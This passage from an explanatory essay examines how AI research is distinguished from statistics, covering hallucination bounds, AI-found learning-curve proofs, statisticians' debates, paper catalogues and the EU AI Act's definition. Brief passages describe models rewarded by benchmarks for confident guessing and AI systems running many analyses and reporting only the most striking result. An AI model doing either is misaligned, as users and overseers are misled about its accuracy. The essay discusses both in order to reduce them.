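$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, m = 364 and perfect calibration, 100 million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18%. With one million the guarantee falls below 8%, so the round figure of 20% holds only for very large training sets.

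Kalai and colleagues derived the newer results from a link between writing and classification. A language model can serve as a classifier that accepts every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. They proved that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, apart from small corrections like those above. This lets them use older learning theory, including the VC dimension. Their result also covers models that cannot represent the right answer. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike. If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

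The bound on birthdays assumes that the training examples contain no errors and are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that users' questions come from the same source. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some does not help with others, and that there are many more false answers than true ones. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version also assumed that each document contained at most one fact and that no unseen fact was much more likely than the rest.

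Most of these assumptions do not hold for real text. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the training text, or questions of an unfamiliar kind, would tend to make a model less accurate, so the lower bound is still informative. That reply does not account for patterns that could make a model more accurate. If most people ate the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn their habits and be right about lunches it had never read about. Kalai and Vempala conceded this and excluded arithmetic and other facts that follow rules. They also found no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, since the title of a real one usually appears many times.

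Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, those that have had pretraining alone, while other researchers have argued that it is inevitable for all language models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. Pretraining tends to make the calibration error δ small, because if a simple rescaling of the probabilities lowered the loss, training could find it. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can trade calibration for fewer falsehoods.

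Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the falsehoods that survive later training. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving one point for each correct answer and taking off nine for each mistake. On average, a guess with a 95% chance of being right then earns 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, while one with an 80% chance loses a point.

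This result counts against equating better prediction with progress in AI. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. A machine meant to answer truthfully also needs another goal, or access to a source it can check. Judged by its aim, the theorem can reasonably be classed as AI research, because its purpose is to explain and reduce a fault in AI systems, even though its central idea is a statistical estimator from the 1950s.

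### A theorem that an AI system proved

In December 2025 AI systems contributed to the theory of estimation. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how performance changes with the amount of data, had asked whether models fitted by maximum likelihood always improve, on average, with more data. They can fail to improve when the assumed model is wrong, and the review's authors knew of no proof that they always improve when it is right.

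Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, published proofs for several standard cases, all of which variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had found. The simplest concerns n measurements from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of the squared measurements. If you use it to predict new measurements, with the same logarithmic loss that language models minimise, the expected excess over the best possible loss is

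$$\frac12\left[\psi\!\left(\frac n2\right)-\ln\frac n2+\frac{n}{n-2}-1\right]$$

for n greater than 2, where ψ is a standard function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. The excess is 0.82 with three measurements, 0.36 with four and 0.23 with five. The model proved that it always keeps falling, and that each new measurement helps less than the one before. It also proved similar results for normal distributions in any number of dimensions and for gamma distributions, which often describe waiting times.

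Sellke and Yin gave the model the open question but no proof strategies. They asked whether the result extended to other cases, checked the proofs and edited the paper. They found one mathematical mistake that needed fixing, a reversed inequality that did not affect the later steps. An unreleased version of the model had proved the first theorem. When they gave the public version the same question without that proof, it proved the theorem on its first attempt and produced the other main results after three short follow-up questions.

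The paper makes the test by community harder to apply because an AI system, which belongs to no department, produced the proofs. The system's ability to prove the theorem is evidence of progress towards AI's goal, but proving a theorem about knots would have been equally good evidence. Whether the theorem itself is AI research depends on what it shows about learning. It shows that maximum likelihood improves steadily in some classical cases where the assumed model is correct, and these cases are very different from a transformer trained on the web.

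AI systems may contribute more to their own development through experiments than through theorems of this kind. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and seeing which do best. If they can, AI systems will be doing research on prediction, and the results will be used directly in training the next model.

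## 2019 to 2026: how statisticians describe their part in AI

In October 2018 about 48 researchers and educators met for the US National Science Foundation to plan the next ten to twenty years of statistics. *Statistics at a Crossroads*, the report by He and colleagues that followed in 2019 (publicly archived in 2025), warned that statisticians would either flourish by leading data science, which combines statistics with computing and knowledge of a particular subject, or "decline and become irrelevant". It put much of the blame on the profession itself, saying that teaching had stagnated, too few statisticians held leadership positions, and some theory served only to add to its author's publications. The committee made some statements deliberately provocative to start a debate. Statisticians have since given very different accounts of how their work relates to AI.

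### Separate aims

He and colleagues attributed the return of the name "AI" mainly to the growth of data. In their account, the algorithms had changed little since the 1980s. AI researchers had popularised the term "machine learning" in that decade, but by the 1990s its methods were so close to statistical ones that researchers from both traditions were working on the same problems. Companies used these methods to detect fraud, manage supply chains and recommend products, and called the people who did this work data scientists. The label "AI" spread in the 2010s, when collections of images, speech and translated text became large enough for programs to mimic human perception and language.

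The ImageNet network fits this history well. Xihong Lin, a Harvard biostatistician, has pointed out that deep learning often did worse than older methods until Fei-Fei Li's group built the full ImageNet collection of more than ten million hand-labelled pictures. Language models fit the history less well, because the transformer, already two years old when the report came out, made much better use of computation than earlier networks.

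He and colleagues held that statistics and ML address essentially the same problems, but that statisticians do not share AI's goal of imitating humans and work instead on "inference and decision-making under uncertainty". This difference in goals does not separate the fields cleanly. A robot choosing a stopping distance on a wet floor has to decide under uncertainty, so a theorem about such decisions could serve AI's goal whatever its author intended. McCarthy also defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, not by resemblance to people. Although He and colleagues distinguish statistics from AI by its aims, their report lists deep neural networks, AI's most successful technique, among the advances in statistics that have helped other fields.

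Statisticians still worry about being overtaken. In the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *IMS Presidential Address* (2025), Tony Cai asked whether statistics would lead in the new era "or be left behind". Cai saw an opportunity in the large volume of text and images that AI systems produce, which by one projection will make up more than 80% of all data by 2030. Someone has to work out what conclusions such data can support. Statisticians who did that work would be studying AI, whether or not they helped to build it.

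### The claim that AI is applied statistics

In *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, Ernest Fokoué, a statistician at the Rochester Institute of Technology, calls AI "applied statistics at scale". He says that he means an "essential identity" between the two fields, not just a shared history.

One of his examples is the generalised linear model, which statisticians introduced in 1972. It predicts an outcome by passing a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function:

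$$\text{expected outcome}=g^{-1}(w\cdot x).$$

Logistic regression uses the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a weighted sum of 2 into a probability of 0.88. A single unit in a neural network can do the same calculation, and a deep network feeds the results from one layer of units into the next. Training a network with the usual loss for classification is maximum likelihood estimation, and Fokoué describes backpropagation as the computational method for carrying it out.

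Fokoué's mathematics is right, but it does not establish that AI is statistics. Developers can train an LSTM and a transformer to maximise the likelihood of the same text, so his description fits both and leaves out whatever made the transformer so much more efficient. A statistician could answer that choosing the form of a model is also statistics, but then statistics includes anything anyone does to make a program predict better, and the claim becomes true by definition. The answer also depends on which methods count as AI. Friedrich, Antes and colleagues (2020) observed in *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* that researchers have no single definition of AI and no uniform way of assigning methods to ML.

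Fokoué also relies on a 2018 theorem about networks with extremely wide layers. As the width grows without limit, training such a network becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts from the most similar past cases. But in that limit the network's internal features barely change during training. The ImageNet network did so well because it learned its own features, so the theorem does not cover the property that most needs explaining.

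His conclusion is milder than his thesis because it treats the two fields as partners. He writes that statistics supplies AI's brain and computer science its brawn, and calls the relationship a symbiosis. He counts scalable algorithms as brawn, although Valiant, in his theory of learning, treated finding a fast procedure as an intellectual problem in its own right.

Jun Liu, who heads the department of statistics and data science at Tsinghua University, makes the more limited claim that AI succeeded largely because it embraced statistical ideas. In 虎嗅网's 2026 interview *人工智能时代为什么离不开统计学？* ("Why can't the age of AI do without statistics?"), Liu cites Geoffrey Hinton, who tried to build such ideas into neural networks in the 1990s, when few people were interested in them.

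Liu's account of statistics is a good reason to resist Fokoué's conclusion. Statistics depends heavily on mathematics, but Liu denies that it is a branch of mathematics, because it has its own questions and values. A mathematician might calculate that a handful of ten balls from a jar of 70 white and 30 black will contain exactly one black ball about 11% of the time. A statistician sees the handful and has to infer what was in the jar. Liu thinks it very unlikely that the jar contained only one black ball, but such a jar would produce that handful 10% of the time, almost as often as the jar with 30. One handful is therefore weak evidence of what the jar contains, and statisticians study how to measure that uncertainty. If statistics can depend on mathematics without being part of it, AI can depend on statistics without being part of statistics.

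Other Chinese statisticians made the foundation argument at a conference in Guiyang in July 2026, according to *AI爆火背后，统计学扮演重要角色* (肖 and 何, 2026), a science newspaper report. Jin Yongjin of Renmin University said that every breakthrough in AI, from language models to causal reasoning, had depended on statistical theory, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the origins of the transformer. Chen Songxi made a testable claim, that smarter sampling and dimension reduction before training would cut the computation, and therefore the energy, that deep learning uses. Patel and Han's finding that better-chosen text made small models much more efficient gives this claim some support. At the same conference, David Donoho emphasised how researchers organise their work, saying that public data sets, leaderboards and collaboration were replacing the old sequence of theory, experiment and verification.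 He also proposed a separate Nobel Prize for data science.

The American Statistical Association has made more cautious claims. In *ASA issues statement on role of statistics in data science* (2015), it called statistics foundational to data science, alongside database management and distributed computing, and accepted that data science includes more than statistics. On 4 August 2023 its board issued another statement, this time on the role of statistics in both data science and artificial intelligence. In *ASA Response to Department of Education's Proposed Priority and Definitions* (2025), the association argued that AI is "built on data, and understanding data requires statistics". It wanted the US government to make statistics a core part of AI literacy, together with computer science and subject knowledge.

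This is a good argument for teaching statistics to people who use AI, since otherwise they cannot judge whether a tool is accurate, but it does not show that a new estimator is AI research. The Association also represents a profession that would gain from the change. A National Academies committee took a similar position in *Frontiers of Statistics in Science and Engineering*. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences announced the report's February 2026 release in *National Academies Release Landmark Report Charting the Future of Statistics* (2026). The American Statistical Association highlighted the "central role of statistics" in shaping ML and AI in its description of a conference session on the report.

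### The town hall of 2024

At the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference, participants argued about how statisticians should change. Donoho and colleagues published the full record in January 2026.

Eric Xing told the audience that developers of language models go against many of the habits statisticians learn. They assume very little about the distribution of the data, fit up to trillions of parameters, and make little use of what linguists know about grammar. They also store numbers at low precision, drop data points that cause numerical errors, and keep adjusting the model after the main training. Yet the models do remarkably well on examinations in law, medicine and mathematics. Xing concluded that understanding is worth having only if it leads to prediction or discovery. He also said that researchers can earn trust without proofs, just as someone who has poured a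 glass of water safely 100 times does not need to present the equations of fluid dynamics.

If the chance of a spill is the same each time, a statistician can calculate that those 100 pours rule out, with 95% confidence, only spill rates above about 3%, because 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. That is good enough for pouring water, but showing with the same confidence that a car's brakes fail less than once in a million uses would take about three million uses without a failure, under the conditions in which people will drive. Anyone who relies on repeated success instead of theory has even more need of "uncertainty quantification", one of the terms Xing had warned statisticians against fixating on.

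Abel Rodriguez, a statistician at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said that handling uncertainty is a strength that sets statistics apart. He called science's "reproducibility crisis", in which researchers could not repeat many published findings, a failure to manage uncertainty. He also defended statisticians' attention to where data come from and what is missing. Dan Nettleton of Iowa State University added that every day scientists still run experiments whose results fit on a laptop, and that they need experts in traditional methods to analyse those results.

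Xing suggested that it can be better to collect more data than to clean and label it, and questioned why statisticians worry so much about differences between distributions. Lin gave an example that bears on this view. Polygenic risk scores predict disease from a person's genes, and over twenty years, researchers had carried out 86% of the relevant genetic studies in European populations. The scores are about half as accurate in Asian populations as in European ones, and about a quarter as accurate in African ones. More European genomes would do little to close this gap. Xing did add that the data collection has to be comprehensive enough, but deciding whether it is comprehensive is a statistical problem.

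Rodriguez and Nettleton both wanted the discipline to change. Rodriguez said that many statisticians lacked basic software skills, and that they were better at studying one data set closely than at designing systems that run repeatedly without an expert watching. Nettleton wanted to shrink the body of knowledge that every statistician must master, so that individuals could differ more. He compared them to the trees in Breiman's random forest, which predicts well because its trees are not all alike. Lin admitted that she had assumed ChatGPT must be overfitting because it had so many parameters. She later learned about double descent, in which the error on new cases rises as a model grows and then falls again as it becomes much larger.

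Donoho called practically every point Xing made "solid gold" and said that statisticians were in denial. Bhramar Mukherjee of Yale advised colleagues to accept that they were unlikely to build better language models themselves.

Xing's case is most persuasive where data are plentiful, and Breiman's hepatitis records were few. Xing cited AlphaFold, which learned to predict protein structures from examples without solving the equations of molecular physics, and he expected similar upheavals in medicine and finance. His advice that theorists explain large and consequential phenomena, such as the learning curves of AI systems in actual use, applies more widely. The researchers who corrected DeepMind's scaling law did this kind of work.

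### Sosa and Betancourt's statistical warrant

Many defences of statistics cite something that machines supposedly cannot do. WashU's *Xuming He predicts an inevitable union between AI and statistics* quotes He, who chaired the Crossroads committee, on correcting the bias in analyses that use AI predictions: "This cannot be done automatically." Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, avoid this kind of argument because technical progress may make it obsolete. They ask instead what must be true for a result to support a claim, regardless of who or what produced the result.

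They distinguish an output, such as a number or a fitted model, from the procedure that produced it and from its warrant, meaning the reasons why, and conditions under which, it supports a particular claim. Their formal definition of a warrant has ten parts. In a study of whether a drug reduces deaths, the warrant specifies that question, the scientifically possible states of the world, and the quantity that would answer the question, which is the difference between death rates with and without the drug. It also covers how the data came about, the analyst's assumptions and procedure, the uncertainty, how the result was validated, how harmful errors would be, and who is responsible for acting on the result.

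An AI system given the same question might fit a model that predicts deaths and report the drug's coefficient. Even if the code is perfect, that coefficient could be the answer to a different question, since patients who take the drug may have been sicker to begin with. Sosa and Betancourt call this target substitution, and they worry that people will easily miss it when the answer is fluent.

Their main mathematical result is about questions that data leave open. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 former patients whether they recovered. Of the 600 who reply, 420 say yes, which is 70%. The recovery rate among all 1,000 is

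$$0.7\times 0.6+q\times 0.4,$$

where q is the rate among the 400 who did not reply. The replies contain no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. If a million patients responded in the same pattern, the range would be just as wide.

Suppose two possible states of the world produce data with the same distribution at every sample size, but the question has a different answer in each. Sosa and Betancourt prove that no method can then converge on the right answer in both. In the example, the two extremes are 42% and 82%. If an estimate counts as good when it is within ten percentage points of the truth, no estimate can be good for both. Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, the method's estimates do too. If they are good 90% of the time when the truth is 42%, they can be good at most 10% of the time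 when the truth is 82%. Convergence would require both figures to approach 100%, but their sum cannot exceed 100%.

Pearl's pill example is an instance of this result. In both, more computing power does not help, but different data can. If the hospital telephones a random 50 of the silent patients and 20 of them have recovered, q is about 0.4 and the overall rate about 58%. An AI system could plan and make those calls, so the limit applies to a set of data, not to machines. Sosa and Betancourt accept that future AI systems may contribute to every part of a warrant.

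They also see a danger in how cheap analysis has become. If 100 independent tests look for effects that do not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An AI system can run 100 analyses in minutes and report the most striking. Sosa and Betancourt cite a bound by Daniel Russo and James Zou on how far such a choice can distort the result. If each analysis has random error of size at most σ, in a technical sense, then choosing among m of them can bias the reported figure by at most

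$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

on average. That is about 3σ for 100 analyses and 5.3σ for a million. AI developers who compare many versions of a model on the same validation questions face exactly this problem, so research on it is useful for building AI even if its authors think of it purely as statistics.

The idea of a warrant is less successful at marking out a discipline. Sosa and Betancourt concede that non-statisticians can do this work and that statisticians can fail to do it. Economists and computer scientists, including Pearl, developed much of the theory about what data can identify. The definition also includes governance, which managers and lawyers would reasonably claim as theirs. And it applies only to claims that depend on data. A computer-checked proof doesn't depend on a sample, so some of AI's most striking recent results need little of what a warrant provides.

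### Departments and degrees

Several universities have added "data science" to the names of their statistics departments, including Yale, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin by 2019, according to He and colleagues. The Chinese University of Hong Kong did the same in August 2025, partly to promote "AI-driven research and training" (*Renaming of the Department of Statistics and Data Science*, 2025). In September 2026 the University of Cincinnati announced a new department with plans to modernise its curriculum around AI and ML (*UC launches Department of Statistics and Data Science*, 2026). Donoho told the town hall that such names imply statistics and data science "can simply be bolted together", and predicted that this would not work.

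The number of bachelor's degrees has grown in both statistics and data science. Pierson reports in *Undergraduate Statistics Degrees Up 474% Since 2010* that American universities awarded 4,942 in statistics and biostatistics in 2020, up 474% in ten years. Data science started much lower but grew faster, from 84 degrees in 2020 to 897 in 2022, according to Amstat News, while data analytics rose from 325 to 767. In the 2025 figures, Amstat News found that statistics and biostatistics were steady and the two newer subjects were still growing strongly. The government had only recently introduced separate categories for the newer subjects, so some of their early growth may come from universities relabelling existing courses. These figures are better evidence of what students want to study than of which field the research belongs to.

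The University of Nebraska's regents voted on 5 December 2025 to eliminate the statistics department at the Lincoln campus, along with three other programmes, including earth sciences and textiles (*Regents approve program cuts to position NU for long-term sustainability*, 2025). The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Final Budget Reduction Plan Implementation* puts the saving from statistics at $1.75 million and shows that a data science degree was also eliminated. The regents were cutting a budget, and their decision is not evidence that AI had made statistics unnecessary.

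In defence of Nebraska's statistics department, *Peer Analysis* counted the departments of statistics or data science at the 186 American universities in the top category for research. Only 16 had no separate department of either kind, and eight of those were medical institutions. The people who did the count had an obvious interest in the result, but they named all 16, so anyone can check. Because they counted the two kinds of department together, their figures show that Nebraska is unusual but not whether statistics is losing ground to data science elsewhere.

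## How paper catalogues, expert surveys and laws draw the line

A researcher who posts a paper or applies for a grant has to choose a category from a list, and an official who enforces a law on AI has to decide whether it applies to a particular program. Neither can leave the boundary between AI and statistics vague, as a university can by naming a department "statistics and data science". The lists and laws draw the line in different places, mostly for practical reasons.

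### One estimator in three catalogues

Suppose a statistician's new paper needs a category. The paper introduces a form of ridge regression that uses the data to set the strength of its penalty, and proves that this form has a lower risk than the usual version.

On arXiv, authors choose the category themselves. The AI category, cs.AI, covers "all areas of AI except Vision, Robotics, Machine Learning" and two others, all of which have separate categories, according to arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*. By this definition, ML is an area of AI, but ML papers belong in other categories. The areas that remain in cs.AI include expert systems, theorem proving, planning, and reasoning under uncertainty. One ML category, cs.LG, covers "all aspects of machine learning research". Another, stat.ML, is in the statistics section and covers ML papers "with a statistical or theoretical grounding".

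The ridge regression paper would fit either ML category. It would also fit math.ST (statistical theory), whose description mentions regression, and stat.ME (statistical methods), which includes model selection. An author can list a paper in several categories but has to name one as primary, and the theorem does not determine which.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, used to classify ML as part of AI but now lists it separately. ACM (1998) made "Learning" a heading within AI. The scheme that replaced it, ACM (2012), lists "Artificial intelligence" and "Machine learning" side by side under "Computing methodologies" and puts "Probability and statistics" in a different branch, "Mathematics of computing". Both branches have an entry for regression further down, so a statistician could file a regression paper under either. The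 change probably reflects the growth of ML more than its nature, since a subject that fills whole conferences is hard to search under one subheading. arXiv's description of cs.AI still cites the 1998 codes and omits the one for learning.

The European Research Council, which funds individual researchers, sorts applications by panel. Its *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026) lists one computer science keyword for "Artificial intelligence, autonomous agents, knowledge representation" and another that groups ML with statistical data processing and neural networks. Large language models, which are what most people now mean by "AI", come under a third keyword, with natural language processing.

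The mathematics panel has one keyword for mathematical statistics and another for the mathematics of computer science, data science and AI. The second keyword is fairly new. An older list, which the Association of ERC Grantees uses to search its members, has only "Mathematical aspects of computer science" instead. That list also groups language processing with AI.

| Catalogue | Where ML stands | Headings that fit the ridge regression paper |
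|---|---|---|
| arXiv | An area of AI, with its own categories | cs.LG, stat.ML, math.ST, stat.ME |
| ACM, 2012 | Beside AI | Machine learning; probability and statistics |
| European Research Council, 2027 calls | Beside AI, with statistical data processing | Machine learning; mathematical statistics; mathematics of AI |

The applicant's choice of panel determines whether mainly mathematicians or mainly computer scientists judge the proposal, but a Starting Grant is normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years with either panel.

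The plain AI heading fits the ridge regression paper poorly in all three catalogues. It also fits the 2012 ImageNet network poorly, because that work belongs under computer vision or machine learning. A paper's absence from the AI heading is therefore little evidence that it is not AI research.

### How the rule changes the count

People who count AI papers cannot rely on a single heading, so they write their own rules. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) based a working definition of AI on the subject tags that authors choose on arXiv. They then used it to train programs that recognise similar papers elsewhere. The definition therefore follows whatever people who post papers call their own work. Because it changes with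 usage, it is convenient for describing current research but makes decades hard to compare.

*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) counts a paper as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of keywords. The team started the list with obvious terms such as "machine learning" and "deep neural network". They then trained a program on the papers in four arXiv categories, cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing) and stat.ML, to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. For each starting term, they added the ten nearest words. AI researchers at three institutions removed terms that might give false matches and added others, and the team repeated the cycle twice.

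The experts removed "hyperparameter" and "convolutional" because both have uses in statistics and mathematics unrelated to AI. They also removed "ML", which means millilitres in many abstracts. These precautions are sensible, but whether the ridge regression paper counts still depends on its author's wording. It counts if the abstract describes "a new machine learning method for regression", but probably not if it describes "a new penalised regression estimator", even though the theorem is the same.

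By this rule, nearly 9% of all papers published in 2022 engaged with AI, and the share had grown by 1,293% since 1985. Duede and colleagues say they cannot distinguish papers that develop AI from those that use or discuss it, so an essay on the ethics of chatbots counts as much as a new learning algorithm. They also chose terms that reflect how people think of AI today. A 1985 paper about an expert system, which was then at the centre of the field, could easily contain none of these terms, and missing such papers makes the later growth look faster.

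Their study does offer some evidence that papers labelled AI-engaged differ in content from other papers in their field. They used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects, and compared each field's average AI-engaged paper with the average of the rest. In mathematics the similarity between the two fell by 7.9% between 1985 and 2023, one of the larger falls among 20 fields, while the AI-engaged papers became more similar to AI papers in computer science. Some difference is inevitable because the comparison uses the same abstracts that the team had searched for keywords, but that alone would not explain why the gap widened.

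The best-known counts of AI publications come from the annual index published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and they show how much a total can change with the counting method. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put the number of AI publications in 2010 at 200,000, while the *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) put the same figure at about 88,000. Both numbers came from CSET, which had changed its method and data sources in between. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a different database and an automatic classifier that assigns topics from titles and abstracts, and it counted only English-language papers in computer science.

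| Edition | Rule | First year | Last year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET's earlier method, English and Chinese | 200,000 (2010) | almost 500,000 (2021) | 2.5 times |
| 2024 | CSET's revised method, English and Chinese | 88,000 (2010) | over 240,000 (2022) | 2.7 times |
| 2026 | Topic classifier, English, computer science only | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 2.5 times |

The rule more than halved the field's measured size but hardly affected its growth over eleven or twelve years. Readers can therefore use any of these series to tell whether AI research is expanding, but their estimate of how much there is will depend on the edition they use.

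The 2026 figures also show how much the number of AI papers depends on whether ML is included. Stanford HAI reported ML as the most common topic, at 37%, but that is a share of topic labels, and one paper can have several. The ten topics in the institute's chart add up to about 529,000 labels, for roughly 258,000 papers. If the chart covers the same papers, the 196,000 with the ML label are 37% of the labels but 76% of the papers. Treating ML as separate from AI and excluding those papers would leave about 62,000. Our statistician's theorem would not appear in either total if a statistics journal published it, because the count covers only computer science.

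Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) drew the boundary differently in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*. They mapped AI by recording which AI terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and divided it into 15 specialities. They classed computer science, mathematics and statistics as the fields where AI techniques developed, and all other fields as ones AI had spread into. They also found that scholars who mainly develop AI rarely collaborate with those who apply it, which is a reason to count the two groups separately.

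*When AI Meets Science* (2026) measures only the use of AI methods. Among works that use any method, it gives the percentage that use AI methods in each of 46 fields from 1985 to 2024. In recent years this percentage grew exponentially in every field except mathematics, though the pattern was less clear in energy. Counting use is a poor way to find mathematicians who contribute to AI, because someone who proves a theorem about neural networks may never train one.

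### Who answers as an AI expert

Researchers who survey AI experts also usually choose whom to ask by community, based on where people have published. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two ML conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. For their 2023 survey they contacted people who had published in six venues, five conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and 2,778 replied. Two of the conferences cover AI in general, and the other four venues specialise in ML.

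Researchers did not have to be trying to build an intelligent machine to qualify as AI experts for the survey. A statistician could qualify by publishing a ridge regression paper at one of the conferences, but not by publishing the same result in *The Annals of Statistics*. Wasserman's theorem about labelled and unlabelled pictures, which appeared in that journal, would not have qualified its authors.

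This matters if subfields give different answers, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups the same questions, including when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and a sample of the most cited AI authors. These groups differ more by community than by speciality, and two of them had fewer than 30 respondents. Grace's headline forecasts combine answers from theorists and people who build large systems, so they cannot show whether theorists and builders disagree.

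Other differences were much larger. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task about 44 years sooner than respondents from North America did. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116. These two forecasts came from the same pool of experts and are hard to reconcile, since occupations are made up of tasks. Excluding the statisticians would probably not remove the inconsistency. Knowing how prediction error falls with more data is relevant to forecasting AI, but it is little help in predicting when companies will automate carpentry.

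### The European Union's definition

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law whose definition of AI depended on a list of techniques. An annex named three groups: machine learning; approaches using logic and encoded knowledge; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". A program that made predictions from a fitted straight line would have counted as an AI system. Some governments and companies thought the definition was far too broad, and the final AI Act of 2024 has no such list.

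Under the Act, an AI system runs on a machine, has some degree of autonomy, and "infers" from its input how to produce a result such as a forecast, text, suggestion or decision. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble still lists ML and logic-based approaches as techniques that make this possible, but no longer statistics. The omission did little to clarify which methods count as AI, because regression is a standard method in both ML and statistics.

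The European Commission tried to clarify the Act's definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it published in draft in February 2025 and formally adopted in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's help site for the Act still carries the July text.

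The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods" (paragraph 42). They also exclude software intended only for describing data, drawing charts or testing hypotheses (paragraph 47). Classical heuristics are excluded too, and their example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula (paragraph 48). Finally, the guidelines exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule" (paragraph 49).

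The Commission calls the capability to infer an indispensable condition for an AI system. Hypothesis testing is excluded, even though it is the standard example of statistical inference, because the Act uses "infer" to mean deriving outputs, or the model that produces them, from data or encoded knowledge.

Excluding chess programs would also have surprised McCarthy because he never doubted that they belonged to AI, though he complained about their effect on the field. Samuel's checkers program might still qualify, because it learned its own weights.

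Paragraph 49 turns on performance, so the same program can be inside or outside the definition depending on the data. Take the warehouse robot that predicts its stopping distance from its load with a line through three points. Leaving out each point in turn gave the line an average squared error of 0.75. Now replace the line with the plainest rule available, which predicts the average of the other two distances whatever the load. Its misses are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its average squared error is

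$$\frac{1^2+0.5^2+0.5^2}{3}=0.5.$$

The average does better than the line, so a literal reading of the paragraph puts the robot's program outside the definition. With 3,000 measurements and a real relation between load and distance, the line would comfortably beat the average, and the same code might count as AI.

More elaborate methods can run into the same problem. In StatLog, a neural network made more errors than a linear discriminant on printed letters but fewer on satellite images. If a linear discriminant counts as a basic rule, the network was an AI system when it classified satellite images but not when it classified letters. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are all close to trivial, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But it did not define "basic", and a company that wants to avoid the Act has an incentive to interpret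 the word broadly.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, published three objections the day after the draft appeared. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues, first, that the Act covers logistic regression despite paragraph 42. On ICCL's reading, the paragraph excludes regression only where it serves to improve optimisation. Paragraph 45 distinguishes between adjustments that make a system compute faster and adjustments to its decision-making model. A public office that used logistic regression to decide eligibility for benefits would be adjusting the decision-making model.

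The Commission's examples support this reading. Those for the exclusion are a weather simulation and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, where ML speeds up or assists an established calculation. Its first example of supervised learning, which it counts as an AI technique, is a spam filter trained on labelled emails, a task for which logistic regression works well. The examples also show that the technique used does not determine whether a system counts as AI. A simple regression that sorts emails or benefit claims can fall within the definition even if a deep network that approximates turbulence inside a weather model falls outside it.

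Second, ICCL finds a contradiction with the Act's preamble, which states that a system goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of these should be enough. The Commission concedes that the excluded optimisation systems can infer, but denies that they go beyond basic data processing, even though fitting a model to data seems to count as modelling.

The third objection is to the reasons for the exclusions. According to the Commission, one sign that a system does only basic data processing is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL replies that a system's age should be irrelevant. The Commission's criterion comes close to making the AI effect official guidance, since a technique would stop counting as AI once people were used to it. Even transformers, which date from 2017, will eventually have been in use for many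 years. The misleading figure in Jordan's ultrasound story came from a conventional statistical study, which weakens one possible defence of the criterion, that engineers understand the failures of old methods better.

When the Commission adopted the final text in July, it kept all the passages that ICCL had quoted.

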